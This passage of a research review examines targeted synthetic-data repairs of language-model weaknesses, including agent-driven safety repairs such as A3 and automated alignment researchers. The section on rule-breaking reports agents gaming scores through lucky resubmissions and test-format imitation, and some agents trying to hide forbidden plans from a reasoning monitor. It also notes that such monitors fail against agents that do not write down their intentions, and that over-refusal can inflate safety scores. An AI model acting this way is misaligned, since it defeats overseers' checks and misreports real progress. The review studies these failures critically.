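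The formula does not account for the size of a branch. If the original set had 400 geometry problems and 2,000 algebra problems, the student would have failed 80 in geometry and 100 in algebra, yet geometry would still receive four times the budget. The rule also assumes that a branch with many failures will benefit from more practice. SwS has no step to test this, such as He and colleagues' trial repairs.

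### Filtering by difficulty

Most of the million candidate problems never reached the student. In the 32B experiment, two large models rejected 78% of the problems they rated for quality. A reasoning model then answered each remaining problem several times, and the method discarded problems on which no single answer appeared in at least half of the attempts. Finally, the partly trained student tried each problem eight times, and the method kept those it solved two to six times (25% to 75%). About 35% of the problems passed this last filter, and 40,000 went into training.

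The difficulty filter also removes some broken problems. It requires the student to agree with the answer key at least a quarter of the time, which provides a second check on the answer. One problem stated that D is the midpoint of BC and that BD is 3 longer than DC, which is impossible. The key gave 15/2, but the student never produced that value, so the filter dropped the problem. A filter that keeps only samples the student gets wrong would retain problems like this one.

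This works only if the lower limit is high enough. Liang and colleagues also present a "hard" problem that the student got right in 6.25% of attempts. It describes a tangent to a circle that passes through the circle's centre, which is also impossible.

Harder problems can still be worth including. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues added 40,000 problems of one difficulty level at a time and trained for 200 steps. Problems the student solved five to seven times out of eight produced the fastest gains, but progress soon stalled. Problems it solved one to four times produced slower gains that lasted longer.

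### Results on large and small benchmarks

Each repaired student trained for 600 more steps on the original and new problems together. For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained the same partly trained student for 600 more steps on the original problems alone. The first three columns of numbers are averages over eight maths benchmarks. The last two are recalculated from the paper's scores.

| Student | Original problems only | With SwS problems | Reported gain | Gain with AIME averaged over 32 runs | Gain on the five largest benchmarks |
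|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 40.4 | 42.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 7B | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| 32B | 60.7 | 68.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The reported gains depend heavily on three small tests. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two years of an American mathematics competition, have 30 questions each, and AMC 2023 has 40. Each counts as much in the average as GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions. On AIME 2025, the 32B student rose from two correct answers to twelve in a single run, and those ten questions account for more than half of its total gain. But the comparison student's two correct answers (6.7%) came from an unlucky run, since it averaged 24.6% over 32 runs.

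Such swings are common. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points between runs, mostly on AIME and AMC. The five larger benchmarks, with 272 to 1,319 questions each, are more reliable. The SwS student beat the comparison student on all five at every size, so the improvement looks real, although it is roughly half the reported figure for the 7B and 32B students.

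The students may also have seen some of the older tests. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models could often reconstruct parts of older benchmark questions, while a Llama model almost never could. Memorisation cannot explain the gains on AIME 2025, because that exam took place after Qwen2.5's release. Averaged over 32 runs, those gains were 3.6 points at 3B, 12.0 at 7B and 7.2 at 32B.

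Liang and colleagues also tested the 7B student on the problems it had repeatedly failed. Compared with further training on the original set, SwS raised the share it solved by up to 20 percentage points in intermediate algebra, but by only about 5 in geometry and precalculus. Both versions of the student still had these problems in their training data, so the result measures learning on familiar problems. The SwS version practiced each one only about a quarter as much.

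Although both students trained for the same number of steps, the comparison does not isolate the effect of targeting. One student trained repeatedly on about 12,000 old problems while the other also received 40,000 new ones, and any new, suitable problems might have helped. In a side experiment that selected existing problems instead of writing new ones, problems resembling the student's failures worked better than random ones.

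### How much the larger models contributed

Liang and colleagues describe their method as free of distillation, meaning that it does not transfer knowledge from an outside model. This is true of the solutions, which the student finds itself. But Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the problems, and specialised reasoning models supplied the answers (Skywork-OR1-Math-7B for the smaller students and QwQ-32B for the 32B student). Even without the working, a correct answer to a new problem gives the student information it did not have.

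In a variant called weak-to-strong, an older maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, supplied the answers for the 7B student. The paper states that the student generally outperforms this teacher, but in its own results table the teacher scored higher on GSM8K and on six of the seven topics in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The teacher scored lower only in geometry and on AIME 2024.

With the teacher's answers, the student improved from 13.8% to 17.5% on AIME, well above the teacher's own 7.2% and close to the 18.3% it reached with answers from Skywork. The much weaker teacher's answers were therefore nearly as useful as Skywork's, provided that filters removed most of the mistakes.

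Liang and colleagues measured the effect of those filters on MATH-500, where the true answers are known:

| Which of the teacher's answers count | Questions kept | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 500 | 80.6% |
| The most common of several answers | 500 | 85.4% |
| The most common answer, if more than half agree | 444 | 94.4% |
| The same, if the student also agrees at least 25% of the time | 407 | 97.5% |

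The last step removed 37 questions, about 15 of which had wrong answers. It cannot remove a mistake that the student often makes too. The rate for synthetic problems is probably lower than 97.5%, because the questions in MATH-500 are well formed and some of Llama's are not.

The self-evolving variant is a better test of whether the method needs outside models, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the problems, judged their quality and supplied the answers itself. Its average score was 1.2 points higher than the comparison student's, or only 0.4 points higher if AIME is averaged over 32 runs. It scored lower than the comparison student on AIME, by 1.8 points on the 2024 exam and 4.5 points on the 2025 exam.

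The student's problems were often too easy, since it solved nearly half of them on every attempt. It also gave them higher ratings than the larger models had given Llama's problems. The comparison with the other sizes is rough because there is no result for the same 14B student with outside help, but it suggests that much of the benefit of SwS came from having a larger model write the problems. "Without distillation" is accurate only in the sense that the student did not copy solutions.

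### Taking hard problems apart

A newer student needs harder problems, and a teacher may not be able to write useful ones just by varying the problems the student failed. Lu and colleagues gave strong teachers a problem with its solution and asked for variations, then kept those that gpt-oss-120b solved on some attempts. Training on the variations gave an average score of 63.9 on four competition tests, compared with 65.3 for training on the original problems. The variations often changed only the numbers or the setting.

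In their own method, MagicBeanStalk, the teacher first splits a solved hard problem into two or three easier ones, and may split those again. The method keeps a split only if seeing the solved parts helps a student with the original problem. The teacher then writes harder versions of the smallest parts and combines them, step by step, into a new problem with the same logical structure as the original. As in SwS, the student must solve the new problem in some but not all of its attempts.

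The student had failed all eight attempts at each of about 1,250 problems. MagicBeanStalk produced at least one usable new problem from 74.7% of them, compared with 43.8% for direct variation. It scored 69.2 in the same four-test comparison. After fuller training, the student's average over eight benchmarks rose from 61.2 to 69.8, compared with 67.0 for the best selection of existing problems.

Much of that gain reflects shorter solutions. Lu and colleagues limited answers to about 16,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, training raised the student's score by 1.5 points, from 75.9 to 77.4. An apparent weakness can therefore be the result of a token limit that is too short. On a harder set of 47 competition problems, though, the gain at the longer limit was still 10.9 points.

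The student also improved on the problems it had failed, solving 25.0% of them at least once in eight new attempts. The untrained student solved 9.5% when it tried again. A student can fail a problem eight times and still be able to solve it, so only the difference between the two rates should be attributed to the repair.

### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on similar data

Failure-driven problems can also be used for fine-tuning if the teacher writes out the solutions. In *Logics-STEM*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried both uses. Their student was Qwen3-8B, which they had already fine-tuned on 2.2 million examples of long reasoning in maths and science.

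The researchers tested the student model on benchmarks and collected the questions it got wrong. For each one, they retrieved the 30 most similar documents from a library of textbooks, papers and reports. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, then wrote two new questions from each document and answered each new question twice. If the two answers differed, it generated more, and the final answer was chosen by majority vote. After the researchers selected questions for difficulty, about 30,000 remained.

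Xu and colleagues list AIME 2025 and MATH-500 among the sources of the student's failures and also report scores on both. The new questions came from documents, not from the tests, but which documents were used depended on what the student got wrong on those tests. Gains on them would therefore be weak evidence of wider improvement.

For fine-tuning, they mixed 34,000 failure-driven examples with varying numbers of examples from the first stage. The last column averages the scores on the six benchmarks they reported. HMMT is a student maths competition, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

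| Second stage of training | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 71.5 | 98.9 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| Fine-tuning, no earlier examples | 83.1 | 71.0 | 97.0 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 earlier examples | 84.8 | 72.1 | 97.4 | 72.2 | 79.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 30,000 earlier examples | 85.6 | 73.3 | 97.4 | 73.3 | 80.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.1 | 74.8 | 98.4 | 73.9 | 81.2 |

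Fine-tuning on failure-driven data alone lowered all six scores, by an average of 1.7 points. With nearly as many earlier examples mixed in, a form of replay, scores instead rose by an average of 0.6 points. The mixed runs also used more data, so longer training could explain part of the difference.

Reinforcement learning gave the best results, but the new problems may not be the reason. That run also rewarded longer reasoning when the answer was wrong and penalised repetition. Without the length reward and the repetition penalty, the student scored 85.0 on AIME 2025 and 70.8 on HMMT, slightly below its scores before the second stage.

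The run also depended on filtering. Xu and colleagues excluded problems on which the student's average score was below 0.1 or above 0.95, and answers that exceeded the length limit. When they switched off both filters, accuracy collapsed early in training. Because they switched them off together, the collapse can't be attributed to the vanishing signal alone.

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that failure-driven data moves the student's weights in a better direction than ordinary data, but their argument supports only faster learning per example. The proof assumes that examples the student already gets right contribute nothing on average. Under that assumption, ordinary data moves the weights only through the failures it contains, so it pushes them in the same direction as failure-driven data, but more weakly.

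In reinforcement learning, problems derived from failed science questions led to a higher score on HMMT, a maths test, than problems derived from failed maths questions (74.8 versus 70.4). Xu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on more data by accepting less relevant documents. With 150,000 failure-driven examples plus an equal number of earlier ones, the average across six benchmarks was 80.6, practically the same as with 34,000 failure-driven examples.

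## Agents that diagnose, generate data and retrain

Most of the methods described so far follow a fixed plan. LLM2LLM, for example, applies the same rule in each of its ten rounds. An agent can check the student's performance after each repair and then change the plan. It might revise its failure hypothesis, write different samples or mix in more general data. This could fix a repair that began with a wrong diagnosis. But an agent that retrains a student many times also has many chances to succeed by luck, so a good final result doesn't by itself show that the agent learned anything from earlier results.

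### What an agent gains from seeing errors

*DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) is a testbed for such agents. In each round, the agent receives the student model's test results and plans what data to write. A separate component turns the plan into training samples, and the student trains on them and is tested again. GPT-4o served as the agent, and the students were small models that answered questions about images, solved competition maths problems or wrote code.

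Khan and colleagues tested whether seeing the student's errors helped the agent by replacing them with random training examples. In the simplest version of the testbed, an agent that saw the errors raised the student's accuracy by 4.6 points on average, compared with 1.1 points for an agent that saw random examples. When the testbed grouped the errors by skill, the gain was 3.2 points. In the most restricted version, where the agent could only add skills and divide the data among them, the student gained 3.3 points when the agent had feedback and 2.2 when it chose at random. On the maths problems, however, an agent that saw errors grouped by skill did slightly worse than one that saw random examples (3.7 points compared with 4.0).

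The agent's quality mattered at least as much. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini cut the average gain in the simplest version from 4.6 points to 0.8.

This comparison shows that access to errors helps an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent learns from its own repairs, because the agent without feedback was never given any errors. A better control would give the agent the original student's errors once and withhold the results of every later round.

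*Learning from Generalization Patterns* (Song, Razdan et al., 2025) divides the loop among several agents in a system called PaDA-Agent. One agent examines 50 of the student's validation errors and suggests a cause for each. The system clusters these explanations instead of the questions, so it can group questions that look nothing alike, as KITE's skill tags can. The first agent then describes each cluster and drafts a strategy for writing samples. Another agent writes the samples, and a third, which uses a different model, grades them and sends weak batches back. The student trains on the accepted samples, and the cycle repeats.

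With 1,000 original training examples, PaDA-Agent improved a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by an average of 32% in relative terms over ordinary fine-tuning. Most of that gain came from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage. Accuracy there rose from 24.2%, about what guessing would give, to 51.2%. On the other three tests, the gains were 2.0, 2.0 and 3.2 percentage points.

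Even on HellaSwag, diagnosis explains only part of the improvement. AugGPT, an older method that rephrases existing examples without analyzing errors, reached 45.2% with the same amount of synthetic data. In a separate comparison, removing the analysis of validation errors lowered PaDA-Agent's accuracy by 3.8 points on HellaSwag and by 0.3 on a science test. A test of 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, so only the 3.8-point drop is much evidence of an effect.

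*Pioneer Agent* (2026) adds a check that both these systems lack. Before building any training data, the agent writes new inputs that should trigger the suspected failure and runs the deployed model on them. If the model handles them correctly, the original errors may have been a coincidence, and there is no reason to retrain. Lippmann and colleagues' study of human and model teachers lacked this check too.

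### A3: a repair that starts from one unsafe answer

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that carries out nearly the whole repair of a safety failure. The researchers built it in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A person or an auditing tool supplies one example of unwanted behaviour, and the agent has to work out how far the problem extends.

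The agent forms an initial hypothesis by describing how the example provokes the failure. Each new hypothesis differs from an existing one by at most two changes to the prompt's subject or structure. For example, if the student drops a correct answer about history when the user disagrees, the agent might next hypothesize that it would do the same in a conversation about medicine where the user claims to be a doctor. These small changes make it easier to see which features of a prompt matter.

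For each hypothesis, a tool called Bloom writes prompts that should provoke the failure. The agent then replaces the harmful part of each prompt to create a harmless counterpart. It runs the student on both and records the safety failure rate and the false positive rate. When proposing the next hypothesis, the agent can consult these rates and sample prompts from all earlier hypotheses. Ten rounds produced roughly 50 to 60 hypotheses for each safety problem, and each hypothesis had 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts.

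The harmless prompts serve the same purpose as the "It could have been a disaster, and I cheered at the end" sentences in the film-review example. One of the problems was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. If every training conversation rewarded standing firm, the student could learn to ignore all corrections. In the harmless conversations, the student therefore starts with a wrong answer and the user correctly objects. The student has to agree in those cases and hold its position in the others.

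The agent next assigns about 70% of the prompts to training, 20% to validation and 10% to an out-of-distribution test, which uses material unlike the training data. The training and validation prompts come from the same hypotheses. The agent reserves hypotheses it considers especially complicated or different for the out-of-distribution test.

Finally, the agent retrains the student with LoRA, up to 30 times in these experiments. After each attempt, it looks at the results and adjusts the learning rate, the size of the LoRA matrices, the number of passes through the data, the weight of each hypothesis and the share of general data. The general data consists of the unrepaired student's answers to ordinary prompts, a form of replay. The agent aims for a safety failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, and as few false positives as possible.

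### How well A3 worked

The main student was Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a model from 2024. Other researchers wrote the outside tests in the table, so those tests are more informative than the agent's own. MMLU-Pro is a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GPQA tests science.

| | Before the repair | After the sycophancy repair | After the political repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% | – |
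| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% | – | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.9% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| GPQA | 31.5% | 33.5% | 31.2% |

The changes in general ability are all within the margins of error of about 2.5 points, and the improvements in behaviour are far larger. Still, the repaired student gave a sycophantic answer in 42% of cases on the outside test, whereas the safety failure rate on the agent's own out-of-distribution test for sycophancy was 5.3%.

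The two figures come from different questions, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of anything. But the agent's test was probably too easy. The agent wrote the prompts and decided which of them counted as unfamiliar. All of its hypotheses derive from a single example, and a tenth of them is only five or six. Any blind spot the agent never thought of would be missing from both the training data and the test.

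Another result suggests that the reserved prompts were not especially hard. For jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, Zhang, Sleight and Benton tried a simpler method for comparison. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that provoked the worst answers, and trained the student on corrected versions of those answers. The student then failed on 19% of the validation prompts but only 12.7% of the out-of-distribution ones.

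That simpler method missed the 5% target on both sets. Zhang, Sleight and Benton attribute A3's advantage to its adaptive hypotheses and its adjustment of the data mix. Both explanations are plausible, but the two methods differ in both respects, so the experiment can't show which matters. The researchers also compared A3 with training on random mixes of its data, using settings they chose by hand. A3 did better, but it had 30 attempts, while the random mixes had five.

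The second student, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, was much harder to repair without damage. With the settings that had worked for Qwen, the random-mix method cut the student's MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%, which is close to guessing on an exam with up to ten options per question. A3 avoided this drop by making 85% of the training data general examples. That left little data for the repair, and the safety failure rate fell by only slightly more than two points.

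Zhang, Sleight and Benton see the collapse as proof of a critical need for an agent that chooses the settings. It does show that settings don't carry over safely from one student to another. An ordinary automatic search over learning rates and data mixes might also have avoided the collapse, but they did not try one. They recommend including safety data in a model's general post-training instead of adding it afterward.

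### Agents that design the training method

A3 chooses its data and settings, but always uses the same kind of training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents much more freedom. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, could invent the training method as well as the data. They tried to correct ten kinds of failure in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters:

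- sycophancy, deception and concealing uncertainty
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source does not support
- social bias and privacy violations
- power seeking
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- giving in to jailbreaks, or to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model is processing)

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, using a survey of the research literature that other agents had prepared. An agent would propose a method, write a short paper about it before seeing any results, and train the student for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the student. The agents shared their code and scores so they could build on each other's findings.

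The score measures how much of the gap between the original student and a perfect one the repair closes. For one benchmark b,

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

If a student goes from 0.40 to 0.70, it closes half of the gap. Each failure had three to five such benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed (the product of the n values, raised to the power 1/n). If a repair closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore has to improve every benchmark to score well.

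A further rule barred the agents in the main experiments from writing the training answers themselves or taking data from any model stronger than the student. A monitoring model read the code for each proposed method and blocked those that broke the rule. The agents therefore diagnosed the failure and designed the training but did not supply the answers. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 74% drew on the student's own outputs. Most also used templates and public datasets.

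The student, Gemma-2-2B, would state a fact correctly when asked plainly but contradict it when the user applied pressure. In the best method for reducing deception, the agent collected the student's plain answers and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. It also planted false statements in some prompts, such as a wrong capital city, and trained the student to correct them. It paired each of these prompts with an otherwise identical one containing the true statement, which the student learned to accept, so the student could not succeed by contradicting everything. The method used 2,000 to 2,600 examples and closed 82% of the gap.

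### Tests beyond the agents' own benchmarks

The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures, according to a summary by Anthropic. Chen and colleagues then used several tests to check whether the improvement extended beyond particular benchmarks.

They kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method improved on the original student in all ten cases. However, some hidden benchmarks differed more than others from the ones the agents could see. For hallucination, the hidden benchmark was a separate dataset, while for power seeking it was unseen games from a collection the agents were already using.

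They also ran the methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They repeated the training on each larger model, so the results show that the methods work at those sizes, not that a repair can be transferred from a small model to a large one.

The most demanding test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One model invents a scenario and talks with the student for one, three or five turns, and another scores the student's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The repaired students did better than the originals on almost every failure and at almost every conversation length. For prompt injection, the score at three turns fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, it fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, even though that method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

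A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. A method at the bottom, whose benchmark score was barely positive, made the student worse than before, at 8.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so the exact relationship between benchmark scores and audit results is uncertain. But much of the agents' later progress on the deception benchmarks probably made little difference to how the student behaved in open-ended conversation.

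Using several benchmarks was essential. When the agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks it had not been tuned for, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment for jailbreaks with three separate teams, each working on a different benchmark. All three teams improved results on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

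### Side effects that the checks caught and missed

A student can score well on many safety tests by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In the jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the student refuse too many requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 28.6%.

The same thing happened in two longer runs, in which twelve agents spent a week correcting ten safety problems at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The best accepted methods lowered the average Petri score from 6.2 to 4.9 and from 6.5 to 4.3, respectively. On the smaller model, the method with the highest safety score earned more than twice as many points as the best accepted method, but it failed the check for excessive refusals. Without that check, Chen and colleagues would have chosen this method and reported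 a higher safety score for a worse model. Of the 73 methods they rejected in that run, 69 failed the same check.

The check on general ability in the main experiments was less sensitive. It used short versions of three tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K and IFEval, which measures whether a model follows precise instructions about things like length and format. A method failed only if the confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score would have to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points for that to happen.

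Smaller losses in capability still passed the check. IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, a pattern that is hard to put down to chance, and in five cases they fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points. The reward-hacking repair also lowered the GSM8K score by 10.0 points. While Anthropic wrote that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", Chen and colleagues more accurately say that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that ability is unchanged.

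### Data compared with training method

Because the agents could change both the data and the training method, Chen and colleagues ran extra experiments on sycophancy to see which mattered more. The student was Qwen3.5-2B, and each row of the table is a single run.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data allowed by the main rules | 4.5% |
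| The same freedom over data, plus a comparison with a frozen copy of the student | 18.7% |
| Any method and data allowed by the main rules | 26.4% |

The comparison in the third row adds a training loss term that measures how far the student's word probabilities are from the frozen copy's. The agents could use this term to make the student respond under pressure as the copy does without pressure, or to stop the student from drifting on ordinary prompts. Adding it made far more difference than freedom over the data did. The best unrestricted method also shifted the copy's internal activations away from sycophancy, so the student had better answers to imitate.

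This result suggests that well-chosen samples may not be enough, but it is narrower than it looks. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers, which supply much of the value in methods like Stan and colleagues', and a student with 2 billion parameters may write poor training data for itself. Fine-tuning on freely constructed data also closed 37.0% of the gap on one of the sycophancy benchmarks but only 1.1% on another, which pulled down the geometric mean and obscured the progress on the first.

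Data alone worked much better in a trial on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The early version had received some initial safety training but not most of what Anthropic gives its finished models. This time the agent could only create training data, not change the training method. It tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

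This is probably the strongest result so far for a small, targeted dataset on a current model, but the comparison favours the agent. Petri audits of the ten failures guided the agent's search and supplied the final score, and the winner was the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic calculated that the agent's data was about 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure. That ratio is a poor guide to how much data complete safety training needs, because Anthropic's full training had many other aims that the audit did not measure. The trial also lacked a control model trained on 2,400 untargeted examples.

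### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues carried out each idea as written and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

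The agents could see their results and try again, which gave them a large advantage over the researchers, who never ran an experiment. An agent's winning score was also the best of about 150, so it partly reflects luck. The geometric mean particularly penalizes untested ideas, because one benchmark that fails to improve reduces the score to zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on general ability scored above zero.

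On deception, Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The two methods shared a central idea, which was to train the student to repeat its own honest answers under pressure. One of Anthropic's charts can make the agents' advantage look larger. It shows them closing 85% of the gap and human researchers closing 20%, but the human figure is an average over six proposals.

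The comparison therefore mostly measures the value of repeated feedback. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own starting point. Letting the researchers run experiments for a few days would have been fairer but far more expensive. The researchers earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware.

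### Rule-breaking by the agents

An agent trying to raise a score may find ways that don't improve the student. Another model reviewed the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same trained student, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent made training data that imitated the format of a test. In eight, an agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group.

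None of the flagged methods became a reported result, and only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The true rate may be higher than 2.4%, which counts only what the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that their agents did not try very hard to avoid detection and often wrote down their intentions. A monitor that relies on written reasoning would be much less useful against an agent that did not write its intentions down.

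### Whether agents learn from earlier attempts

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents improve with feedback. Four agents, built on recent Claude and GPT models, wrote training data for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. All four used the same training and testing systems, and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied worked solutions. After each attempt, the agent saw the trained model's results and could revise its data. Each agent worked on six benchmarks in coding, science, maths and computer use, for a total of 24 pairings of agent and benchmark.

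In 14 of the 24 runs (58%), a later attempt beat the first. Meng and colleagues count this as evidence that agents can improve their data from feedback, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The runs had a median of 4.5 valid attempts. If every attempt in a run were equally likely to be the best, a later one would beat the first in about 75% to 80% of runs with four or five attempts, which is more often than the agents achieved.

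Meng and colleagues also stress that 18 of the 23 runs that continued past their best score ended with a lower one. The only other possible outcome was a tie, since a run can't end above its own best score. The result still shows that agents should save their best student, not just the last one.

Individual runs provide better evidence that feedback can help. On the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%, which is too large a change to be luck. In another run, an agent based on Kimi K2.6 found that its conversion program had been deleting the results of tool calls from the training data. Its student had scored 8%, and further corrections raised that to 21%.

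Still, the original Kimi student had scored 33%, so this work recovered only part of the loss. An adapter that barely changed the student's weights scored 22%, which suggests that some of the loss came from the testing setup or chance rather than the data. In the main experiment, 4 of the 24 final students scored below the untrained model.

Progress is slow partly because agents tend to repeat themselves. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSFT*, gave a single agent based on GPT-5.5 full control of the training data for a small model. The agent could have corrected faulty examples or written new ones, but over 33 rounds it only changed the proportions of the existing categories, and its best result came in round 9. Output from the training jobs also filled its working memory, which the system had to condense ten times. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports the same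 pattern in other agents, which carried out training reliably but settled on a default strategy and kept refining it.

He, Sun and colleagues therefore split the job. One agent ran the training and returned only a short report. Four others studied the training data, the student's failures, the training signals and the history of earlier rounds, and each proposed a change. In an equal-time comparison, these four raised the best IFEval score from 62.35 to 67.10. In a separate comparison, adding an agent that wrote new examples for skills missing from the data added 3.4 points. These gains may be partly luck, because the same benchmark guided the search and measured its success. But the system's behaviour clearly changed. In the run with the four analysts, more than half of the actions corrected examples or replaced answers.

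Agents also struggle to write tasks of suitable difficulty. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues gave five agents a task and records of DeepSeek V4 Pro's attempts at it, then asked them to write a new task that would expose the same weaknesses. As in reinforcement learning, the new task was useful only if the student solved it sometimes but not always, which here meant one to four successes in six attempts.

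Only 15% to 25% of the new tasks met that condition. Those that also passed a check for defects and copying covered 70% to 97% of the intended weaknesses, although each agent had only five to ten such tasks. No agent's total score exceeded 20 out of 100. DeepSeek V4 Pro, writing tasks for itself, judged the difficulty best but had the lowest total score, because more than half of its suitable tasks failed the check. Staying close to the original task is the easiest way to keep the difficulty right, but it produces a copy. The agents had 45 minutes per task. With four times as long, the strongest one did substantially better, at almost the same cost per usable task.

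## Whether targeted data beats the same amount of ordinary data

A repair can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with its target. The repaired student has usually seen more examples and trained for longer than the original, and it has often learned from a stronger model. Suppose a student scores 60% before a repair and 68% after it. If the same number of samples on random subjects would have brought it to 66%, targeting contributed only two of the eight points:

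gain from the repair = (untargeted − before) + (targeted − untargeted).

Only the second bracket measures the value of the target.

### A fair comparison

To measure the effect of targeting, a researcher has to train two copies of the same student on equal numbers of samples for equal numbers of steps. The same teacher has to write both sets with similar instructions, and both sets have to pass the same filters. Each copy also needs the same number of tuning attempts. Few studies meet all these conditions. In SwS, only the targeted student received new problems, and A3 had more tuning attempts than the random mixes. *Targeted Data Generation* included an untargeted set, but its clusters were tiny.

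Even a matched budget can mislead, because a targeted set is usually more concentrated than a random one as well as aimed at something. Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, separated the two effects for a model that outlines camouflaged animals in photographs. They sorted 4,040 unlabelled photographs into 75 clusters and measured how uncertain the model was about each. They then divided 1,000 synthetic images among the clusters, giving cluster c the share

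exp(s_c) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₇₅)),

where s_c is the cluster's uncertainty in standard deviations. For comparison, they kept the same 75 shares but shuffled them among the clusters, reversed their order, or gave the largest shares to the clusters with the highest true error.

Targeting made no detectable difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, models trained on targeted images scored 0.0024 higher than those trained on random ones over eight runs each, less than the 0.0069 needed to distinguish the difference from noise. Targeting based on the true errors gave a lead of only 0.0008 over random images. Reversing the shares to favour the clusters the model found easiest gave the highest average in all four combinations of model and test set, though again within the noise. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, and outlining animals is very different from answering questions. Still, the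 shuffled control is a good idea, and none of the language-model comparisons below includes one.

### When extra targeted samples stop paying

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the make-up of the training data:

error_g = σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g.

Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g, and n is the total across all groups. Adding examples from group g shrinks both of the first two terms, while adding examples from other groups shrinks only the second. The floor δ_g does not depend on the amount of data. The other constants set the size of the first two terms and how fast they shrink.

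If σ_g is zero, ordinary examples help the group as much as targeted ones, and if τ_g is zero, only the group's own examples help. When both sides of a comparison use the same amount of data, n is equal, so the second term cancels out and the whole effect of targeting comes from the first.

Suppose that 2% of film reviews praise a hypothetical better film, and that a student model has trained on 10,000 reviews, including 100 of this kind. For both kinds of review, let σ² = τ² = 2, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 0.03. The error on the rare reviews is then 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.03, or 25%. The table compares the results of adding only rare reviews with those of adding reviews in the ordinary mix.

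| Samples added | Error on rare reviews: targeted | Error on rare reviews: ordinary | Overall error: targeted | Overall error: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
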